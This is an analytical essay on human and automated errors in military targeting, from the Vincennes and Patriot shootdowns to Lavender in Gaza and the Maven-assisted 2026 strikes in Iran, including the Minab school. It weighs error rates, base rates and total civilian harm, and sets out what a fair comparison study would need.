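Unlike the team near El Buur, the team following a white Toyota in Kabul on 29 August 2021 largely agreed about who was in the vehicle. They were wrong, and the strike killed 10 civilians. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, and the team expected another attack. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video.

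The aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, had spent the day driving colleagues around and collecting water. The watchers followed him for about eight hours and mistook his water containers for explosives. The Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, blamed confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and breakdowns in communication.

In the equation for mean squared error, this was bias, not noise. Each member of the team would probably have given a similar answer if asked that afternoon what the car was carrying. Hours of extra watching did not help because the team treated each errand as further evidence, although an innocent aid worker would have made the same stops.

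A program told to look for a white car with a heavy load could have made the same mistake. A reviewer who saw the video without knowing about the suspicion might have avoided the mistake, but one case cannot show how another team would have decided.

The Pentagon at first defended the strike and admitted the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had traced the driver. It held no one accountable, a decision Lewis discussed in PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*. RAND points out that, a decade earlier, assessments in Afghanistan had documented both causes, misidentification and civilians who move into the area unseen, and had identified possible solutions. People can therefore repeat an error for years even when no software is involved.

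### How Patriot classified aircraft

People decided what the car was in Kabul, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq a computer made the first classification for crews of the American Patriot air-defence system. Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion, killing three airmen.

Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its computer compares the object's flight path and other characteristics with those of known threats. One such threat is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and could destroy the Patriot battery. The system also sends an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. If the object's path matches that of a known threat and the system receives no answer, the computer classifies the object as hostile.

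In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on the psychologist John Hawley's more than 35 years of work with the system. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

Few friendly aircraft would have been near Safeguard's targets. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, and when the army introduced the system in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because people cannot carry out every step of intercepting a ballistic missile in the time available. After the war, the army was confident in the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

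### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened. As the pilot began to descend, the Tornado's path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF signal and received no answer. With about one minute to decide, they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

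The board of inquiry traced the missing IFF response to both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the area.

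The board also faulted the computer's criteria for being too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. Like a low threshold, the broad criteria led the computer to classify a descending aircraft as a missile. It would have made the same error with any aircraft that followed that path without a transponder reply. Working transponders normally concealed this bias, so many aircraft could land safely without anyone noticing it.

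US Central Command instead attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the board was right, a different crew with the same training would probably have fired too.

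### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, according to Hawley, Patriot units switched their launchers to standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders a chance to check the target first. On 2 April the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

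Central Command's account differs slightly. According to a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence headquarters, which then also labelled the jet's path as a missile track. In both accounts, people further up the chain added no independent evidence.

The false missile may have come from an interaction between several radars, which would normally provide a check on one another. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

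The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more shootdowns, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to obtain permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The order ended the false positives by accepting a high risk of false negatives, though Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended.

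The army had received warnings long before. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence, and an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Ding cites evidence that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the army neither fixed the problem nor taught operators about it. After the war, the army added oversight to launch decisions and trained crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades.

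### What the Vincennes displayed

The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, but on 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misreported accurate data about Iran Air flight 655. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the captain ordered two missiles fired at the airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

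Later accounts differ on how Aegis, the ship's combat system, had classified the aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. That would make the disaster a case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice.

The US Department of Defense's official report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contradicts them. In a statement attached to it, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which was left to human judgment. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude correctly. It also received a transponder code of the kind that airliners use, but military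 aircraft could send that kind of code too, so the code did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner.

The crew supplied the label "F-14", the name of a fighter that Iran flew. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s. The signal appeared only once and may have come from a plane on the ground, since the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport instead of following the airliner. The crew still entered the aircraft into Aegis as an F-14, so the system displayed a human guess alongside its own accurate measurements.

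The error about altitude came later. The ship's data tapes show the airliner climbing steadily, reaching about 13,500 feet by the time the missiles hit. But the sailor responsible for relaying information on aircraft reported that it was descending towards the ship, and three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. The individual consoles could, but the air-warfare officer passed on the report without checking his own.

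Nobody has settled why the sailors thought the plane was descending. The official report suggests stress and "scenario fulfillment", the explanation Arkin cites in favour of robots. Ding reports that later studies instead blamed information overload and awkward displays. During development, the engineer Matt Jaffe had demanded an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times.

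Another explanation is that the software was partly at fault. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, says that the captain asked about track number 4474, which had belonged to the airliner. The computer had since given the airliner a number from another ship, 4131, and assigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so the answer he received described the jet. Cox presents this as fact, while Ding treats it as possible. If the explanation is right, any crew could have made the same mistake whenever the computer reassigned a number, which would make the error partly a design bias.

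A program that read its own data would have judged the altitude better than the crew did, but it is less clear that it would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the matter, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. The aircraft already carried the designation "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. A program that treated every silent, approaching aircraft as hostile would have been consistent and could still have killed the 290 people aboard.

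The investigators' figures show how many airliners such a rule might put at risk. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Omani air-traffic centre in one week that July. Iran's last confirmed air attack on shipping had been five months earlier, on 2 February. At that rate, about 38,000 such flights would have passed through since then. A plane flying from a military airfield towards a sea battle was far more suspicious than most of those flights, but the base rate of attacks was still very low.

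Another captain reached the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. According to Cox, Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate Sides saw the aircraft climbing and detected none of the radar signals he would expect from an F-14. He concluded that it was an airliner but did not say so over the radio, because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information. The captains' disagreement resembles noise, but voicing it could have saved lives.

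### Two later mistakes by air-defence crews

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's civil aviation authority blamed the operators, saying they had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar with north, which left it off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission.

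This account came from the state whose forces fired, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, called it incomplete. If the account is accurate, a human mistake gave the equipment a consistent bias, because a misaligned radar would shift the apparent direction of every aircraft by the same angle. More careful operators might have noticed that aircraft were appearing in the wrong places, but a second operator using the same display would have shared the error.

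The most recent case was in December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, fired at two American jets within about a minute during flight operations in the Red Sea, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It shot down the first, whose crew ejected, and missed the second. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Investigators found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators called the incident preventable and cited physiological and psychological factors among the sailors on watch. A crew that shares one mistaken belief about what is in the sky can therefore repeat an error almost as fast as a machine.

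### How the cases compare

| Case | Main error | Repetition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misreported accurate data | One aircraft | Investigators recommended better displays within weeks |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Computer's criteria were too broad and the transponder was silent | Likely for any silent aircraft on the same path | Units put launchers on standby |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Radar showed a false missile and an order released the launchers | Second Patriot shootdown in ten days | Air Force withdrew authority to fire |
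| Flight 752, 2020 | Crew left the radar misaligned, by Iran's account | One aircraft | Iran admitted the shootdown after three days |
| Kabul, 2021 | Team shared a false belief | Same causes on record for a decade | US admitted the mistake after 19 days |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Crew lost track of friendly aircraft | Two jets fired on, a third targeted | The admiral who oversaw the inquiry advised giving its report to dozens of units |

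The most persistent error in these cases came from human-run strikes, in which American forces misidentified civilians in one incident after another. Patriot's broad criteria come closest to the repeated machine error that critics of automation describe, but the two Patriot shootdowns had different technical causes. The human error was also harder to stop, because a commander could disarm every Patriot battery with one order but no order could make every soldier correctly interpret a man digging beside a road.

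### The missing denominator

None of these records gives an error rate per decision for people or machines. The Patriot case has the best published figures, but they still leave a very wide range of possible error rates. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives 11 engagements, the total Hawley also uses.

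The board also counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, and concluded that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If every unit could have observed every flight once, the total would be 60 × 41,000, or about 2.5 million.

| What the two shootdowns are divided by | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 11 | 18 percent |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
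| Possible observations | 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

Patriot looks dangerous by the first figure and extremely safe by the last, though both describe the same events. The figures differ so much because enemy missiles were rare, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2 percent of engagements. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to these conditions. It recommended giving operators more control.

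Even the number of errors depends on how they are defined. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. One of the three is an incident in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. The battery launched no missile, but the system may well have made the same kind of mistake about the aircraft.

The most useful number would be how many times the computer classified a friendly aircraft as a threat and the crew held fire. Hawley mentions close calls in 1991, but the reports are anecdotal and don't provide a count. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives a rare figure for decisions not to fire. In 2003, Patriot crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Those were real threats that the crews could safely ignore, so the figure does not measure how many friendly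 aircraft they correctly spared.

Human-run strikes have the same gap. Suppose soldiers mistakenly kill 20 civilians digging beside roads. If they had watched 200 such civilians, their false-positive rate would be 10 percent, but if they had watched 20,000, it would be 0.1 percent. A program that wrongly flagged 1 percent would have a tenth of the soldiers' error rate in the first case and ten times their rate in the second. Nobody writes a report each time a soldier watches a farmer dig a ditch and decides not to shoot. False negatives are also hard to count, because a man whom soldiers let go may plant a bomb that no one connects to him.

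Automated systems could make this gap easier to fill. The Vincennes' tapes recorded every aircraft that Aegis tracked, second by second, along with the buttons the operators pressed. Investigators used the tapes to reconstruct one disaster. A navy could use similar recordings from ordinary days to count how often crews suspected an airliner was hostile and let it pass. To do the same for strikes on people, an army would also have to later identify some of the people it spared.

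## What AI-assisted air campaigns show

An army that knew its error rate per decision still could not work out how many people its mistakes would kill, because that also depends on how often it attacks. For strikes on wrongly identified targets:

total harm = strikes × error rate × deaths per error

Suppose an army makes 500 strikes a month and 10 percent hit the wrong target, which is 50 wrong strikes. New software halves the error rate to 5 percent but also finds targets faster, so the army now makes 2,000 strikes a month, and 100 of them hit the wrong target. If deaths per wrong strike stay the same, halving the error rate saves lives only if the number of strikes less than doubles, which here means fewer than 1,000 a month.

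The formula leaves out bystanders who die when the army hits the right target. In the table, each wrong strike kills three civilians and each correct strike kills one.

| In one month | 500 strikes, 10% wrong | 2,000 strikes, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in wrong strikes | 150 | 300 |
| Deaths in correct strikes | 450 | 1,900 |
| All civilian deaths | 600 | 2,200 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 1.2 | 1.1 |

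Each strike kills slightly fewer civilians on average, but total civilian deaths are almost four times as high. In both columns, most of the deaths come from strikes on correctly identified targets, so better identification cannot prevent them.

A defender of the software could answer that 1,450 of the additional strikes hit real targets. The faster campaign kills 1,600 more civilians, so it saves lives overall if those targets would otherwise have killed more than about 1.1 people each, on average. A missile launcher may well have killed that many, but the less important people and buildings further down the army's list are less likely to. Speed alone adds no harm in this calculation, because an army that strikes a fixed list of targets in a week instead of a month makes the same number of mistakes unless it also checks the targets less carefully.

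### How fast targeting has become

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, could match the output of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. This much-quoted comparison is between exercises and a war, and other improvements in computers and communications since 2003 must account for part of the difference.

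In the 2026 war against Iran, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) cites an analysis by the monitoring group Airwars, which found that the campaign targeted more sites in its opening days than other recent American or Israeli campaigns did, including the one in Gaza.

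At such a pace, the time available to check each target depends on the number of staff. If they have one day to check 1,000 targets and each person works 12 hours, a cell of 2,000 can spend 24 hours of work on each target, while a cell of 20 can spend about 14 minutes. Planners had chosen many of the targets in Iran before the war, so they had longer than a day for those. An army can use the time that software saves to check each target more thoroughly, strike more targets or employ fewer people, but only the first of these lowers the error rate.

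Strikes can also increase for reasons other than software. The United States used Maven under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but ProPublica reported that it carried out more strikes worldwide between Trump's return to office in 2025 and the start of the Iran campaign than in all four years of Biden's presidency. Current and former officials said that the new administration had let lower-ranking commanders authorise lethal force.

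### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of software multiplying the number of human targets comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

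According to the officers, the army changed its targeting policy before it turned to Lavender. It had previously approved attacks on named individuals in their homes only for senior commanders, and analysts had built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended these attacks to all members of the group's armed wing. It did not have enough analysts to identify so many people, so it used Lavender to identify them.

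About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in about 90 percent of cases. The army then approved its general use. One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly to make sure the person was a man. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and had several times allowed more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

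One of the officers preferred the software for the same reason as defenders of automation. He had more trust in "a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The software could not feel the grief that affected the whole army after 7 October. But people still set the threshold, and scoring without emotion does not protect anyone if they lower it in anger. The officers said that the army at times used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and that Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

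The Israeli military denied much of this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

Later reporting also disputes that brief reviews were the general rule. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that the army required at least one piece of intelligence from people to confirm a prediction by Lavender, down from two before the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some troops in the Gaza division attacked without any such confirmation. Both accounts could be true if units followed different practices. Then the same Lavender score could lead to a careful review in one unit and an immediate attack in another, and differences in review would have brought back some of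 the noise that automation had removed.

### Why 3,700 is not a count of wrongful deaths

Lavender marked 37,000 people, but the army did not necessarily attack them all. This is the main reason that ten percent of 37,000, or 3,700, is not a reliable count of the people the army killed because of Lavender's mistakes. Neither +972 nor the Israeli military said how many of the marked people died in attacks. Reviewers may have removed some of the wrong names, and some people on the list will have survived or died in attacks aimed at someone else.

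The 10 percent error rate is uncertain too. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate would also change whenever the army moved the threshold. The reviewers checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, not whether that person was a lawful target. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could count as correctly identified and still be a civilian. The reviewers also probably relied on much the same intelligence as the software, so they would have missed errors in it.

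Above all, the figure leaves out everyone who was near the target. Suppose an army attacks 5,000 people from such a list, and each attack kills the target and two civilian bystanders. At an error rate of 10 percent, 500 of the targets are civilians whom the software wrongly marked, and 10,000 more civilians die as bystanders. A perfect list would prevent the 500 wrong attacks and save 1,500 civilians. Limiting each attack to one bystander death would save at least 5,000, even if the list did not improve. The number of civilian deaths connected with Lavender could therefore be far below or far above 3,700, and the army's limit on bystander deaths probably affected it more than the software's error rate did.

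### Somalia before and after Maven

Lavender was introduced as a new war began, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. A before-and-after comparison is possible in Somalia, because the United States had been carrying out strikes there for years when Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares the two years on either side of that date using records from Airwars, which collects local reports of civilian harm. The table's figures are from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is derived from those figures.

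| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

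The evidence that strikes became less accurate is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk in each strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four. The figures do count against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, since a large improvement would probably have shown up. Shabibi found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he acknowledged that other factors contributed to the rise.

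The strongest rival explanation is that the rules changed. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration dropped this requirement and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. In the threshold model, both changes would increase the number of strikes and the share that were mistakes, even if the technology stayed the same.

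The timing makes the two explanations hard to separate. According to The Intercept (2020), the near-certainty rule ended in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived. Those nine months fall in the "before" period of Shabibi's comparison, although the new rules already applied. Dividing the strikes into three groups would help: old rules, new rules without Maven, and new rules with Maven. If civilian deaths per strike had already risen in the second group, the rules would more likely be the cause.

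Even that comparison would not show how much of the increase in strikes was due to Maven. The program was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, so it may have caused part of the increase. A study that measured only deaths per strike would miss any such effect.

The count also depends on who compiles it. Airwars includes alleged strikes that the US has not acknowledged. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, which analyzes data from 2023, warns that Airwars may be attributing other forces' attacks to the United States. The same problem could affect the earlier years, though fewer other forces were probably carrying out strikes in Somalia then. The undercount in US Africa Command's own figures is much clearer. In early 2020 it still maintained that more than a decade of air strikes and raids had harmed only two civilians,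 the mother and daughter near El Buur. They died four months after Maven's arrival, which puts them in the second period, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Strikes in Somalia later rose again, and this time the arrival of Maven cannot be the reason. The think tank New America counted 21 strikes in 2024, Biden's last year in office, and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, according to ProPublica. The political decision to strike more often was enough to raise the total about sixfold. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the results are also becoming harder to check, because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

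### The school in Minab

The deadliest known error of the Iran campaign happened on its first day, Saturday 28 February 2026. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, in the southern Iranian city of Minab, stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and after the news came, teachers started phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

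Many children were still waiting about an hour later. A teacher who survived told reporters that she was in the yard with her preschool class at around 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps, and that another hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile struck there. Both accounts appear in Airwars' casualty record (2026). The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school, but its analysis of satellite images showed damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

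At least 157 people died. Airwars identified all of them by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Of the 34 adults, 26 worked at the school. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168, and a local prosecutor later reduced it to 156.

### How the building stayed on the target list

By 2018, satellite images showed a football pitch, painted walls and playground markings at the school, which a wall separated from the military base it had once been part of. The American military's main database still listed the building as part of a military site, and officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used that outdated information to create the strike coordinates, according to a news report that Human Rights Watch (2026) cites.

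An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main database, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). A US official similarly told Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, and that the people who developed targets did not know. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a source who told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes, but its findings never reached the database either.

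An army that wants consistency will try to eliminate disagreement between analysts. Such disagreement is usually noise, but in Minab the analyst who disagreed with the official record was right. The correct answer had no effect because every planner got the same wrong answer from a single authoritative database.

The last warnings came shortly before the war, when the platform that staff used to develop targets displayed alerts that intelligence was old and needed checking again. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school.

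That decision had the same effect as a shared error in software, although no algorithm made it. An officer who skips a check exposes one target to a mistake, but senior commanders who skip it for a whole list make every outdated entry dangerous on the same day.

### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

Another check, the Pentagon's program to reduce civilian casualties, had almost disappeared a year earlier. The Pentagon set it up after the Kabul strike of 2021. About 200 people worked on it, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Their job was to map where civilians lived and moved before an operation, keep the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites up to date, and investigate when something went wrong.

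Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department dismantled most of the civilian-harm program in 2025. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of it was gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the center, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists. According to the Bloomberg investigation, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

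Former staff believe they could have prevented the strike, but they have an obvious interest in thinking so. Bryant said people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he still worked there, and the program had not corrected the school's entry even though the school had been visible on satellite images for years before the cuts. Critics of the program argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight might make commanders hesitate. But those procedures require commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and commanders reportedly set aside the warnings that would have prompted them to check this target.

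The value of such a team depends on how many other checks remain. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 sites on a target list have become civilian, and each check independently catches 80 percent of the outdated entries that reach it. With four checks in a row, an average of 0.08 civilian sites get through, so about twelve in thirteen such lists would end up with no civilian sites. With one check left, an average of ten get through. Losing one check matters little while the others work, but the Pentagon lost several at about the same time before Minab.

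### What part Maven played

Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that relying too much on AI was one of several causes of the strike on the school, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. They said Maven had cut the time needed to build and check lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for the school. If that is correct, the software contributed to the disaster partly because people assumed it made a check that it did not make, which could happen even with an entirely accurate program.

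Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, though it later added a function for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

Other officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it was probably a common human mistake in war. Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Hegseth gives this some support. Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the first strikes, which suggests that the building was on a list before the campaign began. People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after the strike team mistook it for a Taliban position.

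Accounts differ on how much of the target selection the software did. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Maven's language model at the time, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets directly. Neither account establishes that Claude or any other algorithm proposed the school.

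On this evidence, people were responsible for the wrong entry, for leaving the analyst's note where nobody would find it and for bypassing the warnings. A staff working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building, but it is much less likely that they could have prepared more than 1,000 strikes for one day. Sources said the checks were skipped because so many targets were needed. Maven's clearest contribution was therefore probably to the number of strikes. The human errors do not cancel out that contribution, and the commanders are still responsible for how they chose to use the time the software saved.

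### The unpublished investigation

Much of this account relies on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its findings by late September 2026, nearly seven months after the strike. According to lawmakers, a general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept it for further review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded its release in July. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

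Cohen also reported that by early July nobody had asked analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency to review all the available intelligence and work out what happened, as they normally do after a major strike. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Other sources said that both could have happened, and that Central Command had restricted the investigation's findings to a handful of officers. Commanders still launching strikes on Iran therefore could not use the findings to look for similar mistakes in their own target lists.

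President Trump has continued to doubt that the United States was responsible. In June he told reporters, "I don't think it was us", and in July he conceded only that old intelligence or an American mistake might explain the attack. The Pentagon has been more open about other cases. In an August 2026 report to Congress, it accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

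### What a fair comparison would need

In Gaza, Somalia and Iran, armies used software while greatly increasing the number of their attacks. These cases do not show whether strikes prepared with software are more or less likely to kill civilians than strikes prepared by people alone. To find out, an army would first have to record what part software played in each strike. The US military has occasionally made this public. In early 2024, a Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets for a group of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that these strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. One group of strikes is not enough to calculate an error rate.

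The strikes would also have to be alike in other respects. In Somalia, the rules changed in the same year as the technology. Weather and terrain matter too, since Maven's accuracy in older Pentagon tests fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. The surest way to make the groups comparable would be to choose at random which units receive a new system first, and to keep the rules of engagement the same for all of them until the comparison ends. This would take little extra effort if an army already intends to introduce the system gradually.

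Investigators would then have to establish who died, using the same methods for both groups and without knowing which strikes had involved software. They would have to check the army's first reports, which in Somalia left out almost every civilian death that Airwars recorded. They would also need a sample of the people and buildings that each group considered but did not attack, which the records of earlier wars lack.

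Suppose that 15 percent of strikes harm civilians when people work alone and 10 percent do when they use software. A study would need about 680 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Somalia analysis had only 217 strikes, which is far too few. The campaign in Iran covered more than 13,000 targets, which would have been enough to detect a much smaller difference.

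Finally, the study would have to report total deaths as well as deaths per strike. If units with the software made four times as many strikes and killed a third fewer people in each, they would still kill more people in total. The study should therefore count every civilian killed in each unit's area over the same period. It should also count the soldiers and civilians the enemy killed there, because the additional strikes may have prevented some deaths of this kind.

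No military appears to have published a comparison of this kind. The closest public figures come from the older Pentagon tests, in which human analysts outperformed Maven at identifying objects in images, but those tests did not measure deaths. The Israeli army reportedly checked several hundred names selected by Lavender and found a 10 percent error rate. Even if that rate is right, it doesn't show whether Lavender made more mistakes than the officers it replaced, because the check did not include targets that analysts had chosen by hand.

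## What human review adds and what it loses

Armies often answer worries about targeting software by saying that a person approves each strike. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, observes that people tend to treat the software's errors as non-critical because they presume that human oversight can correct them. A reviewer can cancel a strike on a civilian whom the software would misjudge every time, but can also cancel strikes the software got right. Because reviewers differ over which strikes to cancel, review brings back some of the noise that automation removed.

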